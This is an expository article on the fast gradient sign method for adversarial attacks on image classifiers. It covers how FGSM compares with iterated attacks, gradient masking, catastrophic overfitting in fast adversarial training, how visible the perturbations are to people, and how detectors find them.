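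Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017, uses the same iteration. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) defines it as BIM with a random start, in which the attacker first shifts every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The random start helps when the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading, and it lets the attacker try several starting points. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

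Later attacks dropped the fixed step size, which *SDM* (2026) calls suboptimal. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs. AutoAttack, now a common test of defences, combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square. FAB searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square is a random search that needs no gradients.

### One step against many on classifiers

On a linear model, a single signed step is already the worst change within the limit, so extra steps add nothing. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested FGSM and PGD on logistic regression, measuring the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Both attacks lowered the AUC from 0.9040 to 0.8643, 0.8156 and 0.7580 at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the paper's input scale, with identical results to four decimal places.

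The gap is large on deep networks. Cinà and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers, four of them with some kind of defence. On average, FGSM did 62.9% as much damage as the ideal attack, against 94.6% for BIM and 97.5% for APGD. These figures average over many values of ε, so they don't give success rates at any one value. The search over ε also favours FGSM, because it can use a smaller step when the full one overshoots. Even so, for an average of 2.4% of the images, FGSM failed at every ε tried.

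Most of the benefit of repeating the step comes early. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A network trained on PGD examples kept 48.4% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, 46.7% under 20 and 46.3% under 50. AutoAttack, which combines different attacks, reduced accuracy to 44.3%, a further drop about as large as the one from the last 40 steps of PGD. For another network, trained by a single-step method called LIET, going from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 6.

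### Transfer to other models

A stronger white-box attack isn't always the better choice when the attacker has only a substitute model. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) tested this in malware detection, with a neural network as the substitute and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as the target. FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at every ε. Its best result was 52.89%, compared with 45.19% for PGD.

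One possible reason is that repeated steps fit the change to details of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Another is that PGD's changes were 21.4% smaller on average, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that larger changes transfer better. Under the same ε, an iterated attack can leave some values short of the limit, while FGSM normally moves them the full distance. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations. The result also may not apply to images, because features of a program file behave differently from pixels.

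### Gradient masking

A network can withstand FGSM because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist within the limit. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, the loss might be low at the original image and at distance ε, with a peak in between. FGSM jumps over the peak, but an attack with smaller steps can find it.

One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in AttackBench has a defence that obscures gradients. Against this classifier, FGSM did 51.8% as much damage as the ideal attack, while the best implementation of APGD did 95.8%. Someone who tested it only with FGSM would greatly overestimate its robustness.

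Masking can arise unintentionally. Training lowers the loss, and if the training images come from a weak attack, one way to do that is to make the attack fail. FGSM is especially prone to this because developers have used it so widely for training.

### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues used the method's speed to make adversarial training practical. They replaced the ordinary loss with an average of two terms, one for the original image x and one for its FGSM version x′:

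0.5 × J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 × J(θ, x′, y)

For each batch, the program makes new FGSM images using the network's current weights. But gradient descent then updates the weights as if those images were fixed. The slope of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so the gradient doesn't include how the FGSM images would change with the weights.

For logistic regression, this training has a simple form. Write m for the margin, which is the score multiplied by +1 or −1 so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). FGSM lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on the attacked image is

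ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

The formula printed in the 2014 paper gives the ε term the wrong sign for one of the two classes. The term resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however well the model does, while the effect of the ε term fades once the margin is large. This difference affected results on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from FGSM training with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, but a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the network's error on its training images above 5%.

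FGSM training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A maxout network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network with 1,600 units per layer averaged 0.782% error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training.

The effect on digits attacked with FGSM was much larger, with the error rate falling from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made on the new one.

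The white-box attack on the new network produced an error rate of 17.9%, slightly lower than the 19.6% from examples made using a different network. An attacker who can use the network's own gradients should normally do better than one who can't. The difference is small and comes from one experiment, but it may be an early sign of gradient masking. The 2014 paper reports no test with an iterated attack.

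### Label leaking

FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the pattern of changes can reveal that label, as it does in a two-class linear model. A network trained on FGSM images could learn to classify them by this pattern instead of by the picture. It would then do well on FGSM images, sometimes better than on ordinary ones, without being robust.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio named this problem label leaking. The usual remedy is to compute the step from the network's predicted label, so the pattern no longer depends on the correct label. Label leaking affects iterated attacks less because their changes are more varied and harder for the network to recognise.

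*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a related idea, that the network overfits to the attack's changes as if they were a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger in the input.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network being trained on FGSM examples can suddenly lose its robustness to iterated attacks while still resisting FGSM. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this loss in a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Its accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the training data). The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

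Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0. The training attack's direction was no longer useful, so from then on the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

A weak iterated attack, with three steps of 2 levels each, didn't reveal the problem. Accuracy against it rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. The only warning was a gradual fall in the cosine similarity over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, which a check once per epoch would miss.

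*Single-step Adversarial Training for Semantic Segmentation* (Wiens and Hammer, 2022) describes one explanation, from Kim, Lee and Lee, for why networks trained with FGSM can remain vulnerable to iterated attacks. Because the step size is fixed, training rewards correct predictions at the original image and at distance ε, but not in between. The network can therefore still be wrong at intermediate distances, where an iterated attack finds the error.

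The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss, as in the two-pixel example above. A few of these appeared as an early sign before the collapse, and penalizing them during training prevented it.

Pan explains the collapse in terms of the model's weights. Pan varied the weights along a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but in the comparisons made after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring back the robust weights. This is compatible with the other accounts, which describe how the loss changes around an image. However, Pan's mathematical argument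 is informal, and the detailed measurements come from a single training set-up.

### The random start and later remedies

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed starting FGSM from a random point. The attacker adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, then takes a signed step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to ε. The distance from the original image varies, so the network can't simply adapt to one fixed step. The researchers also checked robustness to an iterated attack during training and stopped training when that robustness fell.

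Pan and Yao compared the random start with other fast methods, using the same network, training schedule and data for each. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with the standard deviation for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% | 1,996 |
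| Random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% | 2,937 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% | 7,027 |

Adding a random start improved on plain FGSM without extra computation, but the results varied widely between runs, which Pan and Yao see as a sign that training with it can still collapse. Some failures also don't show up in the benchmark, because it uses the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 during training. The 37.3% for plain FGSM was therefore not measured at the end of a collapsed run.

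N-FGSM uses stronger noise and, according to *SORA*, drops the clipping. It was steadier than the random start and almost as fast. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, but the extra gradient calculations used up most of the time saved by taking one step. LIET removes label information during training and came within half a point of PGD on both collections.

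NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, measured across the whole batch. It did slightly better than LIET on CIFAR-10 but far worse on CIFAR-100, so a remedy that works on one dataset can fail on another.

Pan's 2026 remedy uses the running average of the weights, which programs often keep anyway. Once per epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images and resets the network to the averaged weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. Pan combined this with training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it.

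The average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, level with or slightly above PGD with weight averaging. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD. But the result depends on when the reset happens. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset also can't restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lose it too.

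The evidence for this remedy is still limited. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark, helped develop LIET, and took the results for competing methods from the benchmark without rerunning the methods.

Plain FGSM is more stable when training starts from a network that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned such networks with ε = 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and saw no collapse. For their main network, average accuracy under PGD-10 was only 0.39 points lower at ε = 4 and 1.39 points lower at ε = 8 than after fine-tuning with a seven-step attack. The gap was also small under AutoAttack on two of the five datasets. Adding a random start or GradAlign gave no overall gain in robustness.

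Training that updated all the weights began to overfit at ε = 12, and at ε = 16 FGSM fell 10 points behind the seven-step attack. Training only the final layer kept FGSM stable up to ε = 32, perhaps because the earlier layers retained the features that made the network robust.

### Choosing the step size for segmentation

Segmentation networks take a lot of computation to train, which makes single-step adversarial training attractive. Wiens and Hammer found that catastrophic overfitting also occurs in these networks. They trained the network PSPNet with FGSM at a fixed ε of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 8 levels out of 255. On Cityscapes, its mean IoU under FGSM was highest at ε = 0 and ε = 0.03 and dipped in between, as expected from the fixed-step explanation. Under ten-step BIM, its mean IoU fell quickly.

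Their solution is to calculate a new step size for each image. For each pixel, they take the logit of the correct class and subtract the highest logit among the other classes. The result is positive when the network labels the pixel correctly. They average this margin over all the pixels, giving ḡ, and compute its gradient with respect to the image. Under the straight-line approximation, a signed step of size ε that reduces the margin lowers ḡ by ε‖∇ₓḡ‖₁, where ‖∇ₓḡ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The step that brings ḡ to zero is therefore

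ε = ḡ / ‖∇ₓḡ‖₁

If the average margin is 1.24 and the absolute gradient entries add up to 0.62 per level, the step is 2 levels. The calculation uses only the gradient that the attack already computes. Wiens and Hammer call this method the Fast Newton Method, because Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero uses the same approximation.

FGSM training with random step sizes made the network considerably more robust to ten-step BIM than training with a fixed step size did, and the step sizes calculated by the Fast Newton Method did better still. On Cityscapes, the Fast Newton network was as robust as one trained on three-step BIM at larger values of ε and more robust at small ones. Adversarial training added 12.0% to the training time with the Fast Newton Method and 45.9% with BIM. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the increases were 31.2% and 98.2%, and the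 two networks were about equally robust.

These comparisons support varying the step size, but the test was fairly mild because Wiens and Hammer used only FGSM and ten-step BIM with the ordinary loss, not attacks built for segmentation. The average margin is also a rough guide for an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels, because a few pixels with very large margins can keep it positive after the network has mislabelled many others.

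### When FGSM is a useful test

FGSM can show that a network is vulnerable at a given ε, but not that it is robust, because another attack of the same size may succeed where FGSM fails. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size.

FGSM is a good first check for an undefended network. It is exact for logistic regression, fast enough to run on every image at many values of ε, and close in strength to iterated attacks when ε is small and the gradients are reliable. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and simple benchmarks such as MNIST, and treats PGD as the stronger reference.

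FGSM can also help find faults in other tests. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps should normally do at least as well as FGSM under the same limit. If it does worse, the tester should suspect a programming error, badly chosen steps or masked gradients. Accuracy that rises as ε grows is another warning, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change.

FGSM is a poor test of a network trained on FGSM examples or one whose defence obscures its gradients. In both cases, high accuracy may only show that this attack has failed. Testing with PGD alone can also mislead. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, LIET was more accurate than PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-50 (55.97% against 54.17%), but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (49.99% against 50.49%). Showing that a defence works therefore requires AutoAttack or a comparable set of attacks, including at least one that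 doesn't rely on gradients.

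## Can people see the change?

An FGSM step has the same size at nearly every pixel, so the amount of noise it adds is easy to calculate. Whether anyone notices that noise depends on the picture, the viewing conditions and the viewer's task. A viewer may spot the change only when comparing the altered image with the original. The object may still be easy to recognise even when everyone notices the noise.

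### How much noise a uniform step adds

The mean squared error (MSE) between two images is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. If every value moves by ε levels on the 0 to 255 scale, every squared change is ε², so the MSE is also ε². The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 20 · log₁₀(255 / ε)

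A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and doubling ε lowers it by about 6 dB.

| ε (levels out of 255) | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| 2 | 4 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 256 | 24.0 dB |
| 64 | 4,096 | 12.0 dB |

The best-known results of 2014 are at opposite ends of this table, with a change of about one level for the GoogLeNet photograph and about 64 for the MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call the change to the photograph imperceptibly small, but they don't report testing whether people could see either change.

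Clipping lowers the MSE. A value that can rise by only 5 levels instead of 8 has a squared error of 25 instead of 64. In most photographs, the effect is small. If a tenth of the values are pure white and FGSM would raise half of these without clipping, 5% of all values don't change. With ε = 8, the MSE falls from 64 to 60.8 and the PSNR rises from 30.1 to 30.3 dB. The effect is larger in MNIST, where about half of the values might hardly move. The MSE for ε = 64 would then be about 2,048, and the PSNR would be 15 dB instead of 12.

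Iterated attacks also tend to have a lower MSE than FGSM because they change some values by less than the limit. If half of the values ended up 8 levels from the original and the other half 4, the MSE would be 40 and the PSNR 32.1 dB.

### What the eye picks up

Noise of a fixed size shows most where the picture is smooth. In a clear sky, on a painted wall or on softly lit skin, neighbouring pixel values may differ by only two or three levels, so FGSM noise with ε = 8 is the strongest pattern there and makes the area look grainy. In grass or gravel, neighbouring values may differ by 40 levels or more, and the same noise is hard to pick out. This effect is called visual masking. Sharp edges similarly hide nearby noise. Since FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, it adds as much noise to the sky as to the grass, even if the network hardly responds to the sky.

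The method can also change a pixel's colour, because the gradient has separate signs for red, green and blue. If all three values move in the same direction, the pixel gets lighter or darker. In the other six of the eight possible combinations, its colour shifts, for example towards green if green rises while red and blue fall. If the signs were independent, three-quarters of the pixels would shift in colour, which would look like coloured speckle.

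The three changes also partly cancel out in brightness. A common formula for brightness gives red a weight of 0.299, green 0.587 and blue 0.114, so the typical change in brightness with independent signs is

ε × √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) ≈ 0.67ε

The eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, so this cancellation makes the noise somewhat harder to see than grey noise with the same ε.

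From a distance, the eye blends neighbouring pixels. Blending four pixels whose signs are independent halves the typical noise. Enlarging the image makes the individual pixels easier to see again.

The max norm does not depend on where a change is or on the neighbouring pixel values. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers it because it is better than other norms at indicating whether an altered image should keep its label. His examples include a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are a Euclidean distance of 3.21 apart, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

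An FGSM step of 0.25 on all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7, or about 5 if half of the pixels don't move. A Euclidean limit that allows this step would also allow an attacker to turn the digit 7 into the digit 9. In the max norm, the two digits are 0.996 apart, so a limit of 0.25 prevents that change. This is a good reason to use the max norm for deciding whether the correct label has changed, but it doesn't show that people will overlook the noise.

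### Measures designed to match perception

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure. As *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, explains, it ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean greater similarity. For a patch whose average brightness stays the same, the usual formula reduces to

SSIM = (2c + C) / (v + v′ + C)

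Here v and v′ are the variances of the original and altered patches, c is their covariance, and C is a constant, normally 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, c equals v, and v′ equals v + ε².

Suppose ε is 8 and the pixel values in a patch of sky have a standard deviation of 2, so v is 4. The SSIM is then (8 + 58.5) / (4 + 68 + 58.5), or 0.51. For a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40, the SSIM is 0.98. The MSE is 64 in both patches, so only SSIM reflects masking.

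Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Identical images score 0. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, gives average values of both measures for its adversarial images.

| ε (levels out of 255) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
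| 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The paper doesn't call any of these changes imperceptible, because a low measured distortion doesn't prove that a person would miss the change.

SSIM can also be misleading. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports that swapping an actor's face for an actress's gave an SSIM of 0.95 with the original photograph, while adding uniform noise, which left the person the same, gave only 0.87. An image of a horse that had been slightly rotated or shifted scored just 0.36 against the original.

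### Comparing an altered image with the original

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues asked 18 people to rate adversarial images shown beside the originals. They applied six attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, at five strengths each to twelve photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, which gave 360 images. Participants sat under controlled lighting, about seven times the picture's height away, and scored each image from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The average scores covered the whole scale, so adversarial noise can be anything from invisible to very annoying.

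The researchers then compared the scores with 18 measures of image difference. MAD (most apparent distortion), another measure based on human vision, had the highest correlation with the scores, at 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 for PSNR, 0.94 for SSIM, 0.91 for Euclidean length and only 0.52 for the max norm. All the images were the same size, so PSNR and Euclidean length ranked them identically, and both had a rank correlation of 0.958 with the scores.

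The max norm did badly partly because the test pooled attacks that distribute their changes differently. Among FGSM images alone, the MSE is ε² apart from clipping, so the max norm and PSNR would rank the images in nearly the same order. The low correlation shows that the same ε can look very different from one attack to another, but not that ε is a poor guide to the visibility of FGSM noise. The FGSM settings ran from 0.002 to 0.4, but they are hard to convert into levels because the paper doesn't give the pixel scale.

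*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is a better source for a threshold in levels. In its experiment, participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change gradually until they could just notice it. They could return to the original at any time. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks.

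At the median threshold, FGSM noise changed the panda photograph's 268,203 values by a total of 1,068,581 levels, an average of 4.0 levels each, or a PSNR of about 36 dB. For PGD noise on the macaw, the median threshold was a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. These figures don't show which attack is easier to see, because the pictures differ.

Another change also moved every value by the same amount, but raised dark values and lowered light ones, which reduces contrast. On the panda, people noticed this only at a median of 9.5 levels. At equal strength, it has the same max norm, MSE and PSNR as unclipped FGSM noise, so none of these measures explains why people noticed the noise at less than half the strength. The likely reason is that FGSM noise varies from pixel to pixel, whereas the loss of contrast is smooth across large areas.

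Location and colour also mattered. When the change affected only the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph, the median threshold was 62 levels if the pixels were scattered and 37 if they were around the cat's eyes. On the panda, people noticed a change to only the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5 levels, but noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels at 31. The panda is black and white, so all three colours of a pixel usually moved in the same direction, which mainly changed its brightness.

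In both comparisons, the changes affected 288 values by equal amounts, so any measure based only on the sizes of the changes would score them the same. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM didn't match people's judgements either, although it did well in the side-by-side ratings. One reason for the difference may be that those ratings ranged from invisible to very annoying, so any measure that rises or falls steadily with the noise would correlate well with them. Sen and colleagues looked only at the threshold of visibility and included changes that don't resemble noise.

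Their results also suggest that learned distances such as LPIPS may exaggerate how visible an attack is. They measured how far each just-noticeable change moved the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that the adversarial noise targeted. On the macaw image, the median distance was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. Learned distances are based on a network's responses, which an attack is designed to disturb. LPIPS would normally use a different network from the one under attack, which may reduce the problem.

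### Noticing noise in a single image

People who come across an adversarial image usually don't have the original to compare it with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked them to judge photographs of birds one at a time. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, for a total of 50 images. One version was unaltered, and the others had ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

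Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes. They identified the altered images more than half the time at ε = 4 and more than 80% of the time at ε = 8. Spotting the changes was easier in the test than it would be in everyday life, because participants had seen labelled examples, knew what to look for and saw each photograph five times. Bird photographs also often have blurred backgrounds, where noise is easy to see.

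The survey images came from attacks on two image classifiers. The paper doesn't name the attack, but its other experiments use iterated attacks. If the survey used them too, plain FGSM would probably be at least as easy to notice at the same ε, since it normally changes every pixel value by the full ε.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text, and reports that people noticed its changes far less often. Participants labelled each of 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. They also mislabelled more clean images at ε = 8, which suggests that they found it hard to tell the two apart.

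The difference between 27.4% and more than 80% at the same ε could come from the attacks, the photographs or the examples that Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw first. Neither study separates these causes. In both, participants knew that some images had been altered, so people with no reason to suspect a change would probably notice less.

Researchers who want altered photographs to look normal choose small values of ε. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to protect photographs from being used to customise image generators. The method limits the change to 4 levels out of 255, which the paper calls imperceptible. Earlier methods allowed about 25 or 32 levels, and the paper says that larger limits make the noise easy to see.

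### FGSM compared with iterated and optimised attacks

An attack that fools a network more effectively can be harder to see. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) compared FGSM and PGD on a photograph of peppers at ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. It measured roughness using gradient energy, which is higher when neighbouring pixels differ more. FGSM raised gradient energy to 4.1 to 5.0 times its original value, while PGD, the stronger attack, raised it to 1.9 to 2.2 times. This is only one photograph, but rougher noise at the same ε should be easier to see in smooth areas.

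LPIPS scores also suggest that FGSM's changes are easier to see than PGD's. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) applied both attacks to 1,000 photographs. In the strongly distorted images for which it gives averages, LPIPS was 0.56 for FGSM and 0.45 for PGD. The FGSM images had also changed more in total, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from the pattern of the noise.

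Optimised attacks can make still smaller changes. DeepFool, one of the six attacks that Fezza and colleagues tested, searches for a nearby image that the network classifies differently, and the participants often couldn't see its changes. FGSM moves nearly every value by ε even when a much smaller change would fool the network.

The M-Attack-V2 paper also compared the visibility of four optimised attacks at ε = 16. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the two versions of M-Attack. Participants had been told that only half the images were adversarial, but all 40 were. Because each person picked 20, the percentages had to average 50% however visible the noise was, so they aren't detection rates. They do show that visibility varied between attacks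 with the same ε.

### Recognising the object

Noise can be obvious without making an object hard to name. Sharif and colleagues tested this with small CIFAR-10 photographs, shown at their original size and enlarged two and four times. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. The other two saw adversarial images with the same limit on the change, but the researchers adjusted the noise to maximize SSIM for one group and minimize it for the other.

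One experiment used a max norm limit of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, so no pixel value could change by more than about 25 levels out of 255. A separate experiment used changes with a Euclidean length of 6 on the same scale, or a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels. Each experiment had 99 participants.

| Images | Correct, max norm of 0.1 | Correct, Euclidean length of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 93% |
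| Adversarial, high SSIM | 79% | 89% |
| Adversarial, low SSIM | 36% | 57% |

People's accuracy could be 79% or 36% at the same max norm, so ε alone doesn't determine whether they recognise the object. The experiment used PGD. Plain FGSM doesn't adjust SSIM in either direction, so its effect on accuracy might fall between these two figures. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people would probably recognise objects more easily in a larger photograph with the same noise.

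Viewing time also matters. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw images only briefly made more mistakes on adversarial images than on unaltered ones. Flipping the noise pattern before adding it to the image caused fewer mistakes, so the amount of noise wasn't the only cause. Sharif and colleagues point out that these changes were larger than those in most attacks.

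With very large changes, a network can recognise an image better than people can. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used repeated gradient steps to keep a network's answer correct while moving the image at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, with a root-mean-square change of about 74 levels, the attacked network still got every image right. A second network, which Borji used as a rough substitute for human observers, got 48.5% right. Random noise of the same Euclidean length reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the attacked network, but five is too few to estimate the gap reliably.

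### When the change is easy to see

The evidence doesn't support the claim that people can easily see FGSM noise in a photograph when ε is 1 or 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, as in the GoogLeNet photograph of 2014. Even people who were looking for changes of this size did poorly at spotting them.

At ε = 4, the noise is close to the limit of what someone can see when switching between the altered image and the original. A viewer who knows what to look for may also see it without the original. At ε = 8, an attentive viewer would probably see the noise in a small photograph with smooth areas on a computer screen. This is much less certain with a heavily textured picture, a quick glance or a small phone screen.

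At ε = 16 and above, plain FGSM noise should be easy to see in most photographs, although the low detection rates for M-Attack-V2 show that this isn't true of every attack with the same limit. The FGSM estimate is based mainly on the thresholds Sen and colleagues measured and on the large amount of noise FGSM adds. None of the single-image tests gives a detection rate for plain FGSM.

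## Can software detect the change?

Software can detect FGSM noise that people miss, because it can measure a faint pattern across the whole image. A detector usually doesn't have the original image to compare with, so it looks for patterns that ordinary photographs rarely contain.

### Traces in neighbouring pixels

In a flat patch of a greyscale image, every pixel might have the value 120. An FGSM step with ε = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale changes each pixel to either 118 or 122, so neighbours that used to be equal now either match or differ by 4. A person would probably not notice the change, but a program that counts pixel values would find spikes at 118 and 122 instead of a single spike at 120.

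In a real photograph, camera noise blurs these spikes. The loss of correlation between neighbouring pixels is a more dependable trace. Suppose that the values in a smooth patch have a variance of 4 and that neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, which gives a covariance of 3.6. If the signs of the FGSM step are unrelated to each other and to the picture, the step adds ε² to the variance and nothing to the covariance. With ε = 2, the correlation falls to

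3.6 / (4 + 4) = 0.45

With ε = 8, it falls to 0.05.

The noise also adds high-frequency energy, which comes from rapid changes between nearby pixels. Smooth areas of photographs have little of it. One simple measure is the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels. In this patch, it is 2 × (4 − 3.6) = 0.8 before the attack. The step adds 2ε², so ε = 2 raises it to 8.8. Real FGSM signs are not fully independent, because neighbouring pixels feed into the same filters in the network, so the actual traces can be weaker than calculated here.

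### Classifiers trained on clean and attacked images

The most direct detector is a second classifier that takes the image, or the first network's internal responses to it, and scores how likely the image is to be adversarial. It flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags.

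*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reviews the first detectors of adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images, and Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to its inner layers. Carlini and Wagner later found that most early detectors worked only on small images or on datasets with few classes.

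A detector by Lu and colleagues did better on large photographs. It records which units in the classifier's late layers are active, on the theory that adversarial images activate unusual combinations. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Against FGSM with ε = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, it caught 82.6% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of clean ones. At ε = 8, it caught 95.4% with 5.1% false alarms. It did slightly worse against iterated FGSM, catching 79.8% with 22.5% false alarms at ε = 2. Against Carlini and Wagner's optimised attack, it did little better than chance, catching 51.9% with 46.7% false alarms.

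Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, trained a stronger detector, SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis (detecting messages hidden in images). They used 15,651 photographs, each paired with an FGSM version, and set the threshold to give 5% false alarms. They then tested it on FGSM and three other attacks, including a PGD variant that limits the Euclidean length of the change, and DDN, which searches for a change with a small Euclidean length.

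| Attack | Average Euclidean length of the change (levels) | SRNet detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 93.5% |
| PGD (Euclidean) | 84 | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97 | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 94.8% |

The changes were very small. Bonnet and colleagues raised the strength of FGSM only until the classifier mislabelled the image, then rounded the result to whole levels. A length of 286 across the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image equals a root-mean-square change of about 0.74 levels. FGSM was the only attack in SRNet's training data, yet SRNet detected the other attacks just as often, so all four must leave similar traces. With at most 1,000 test images, the differences between the detection rates are too small to rank the attacks.

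### Comparing predictions before and after smoothing

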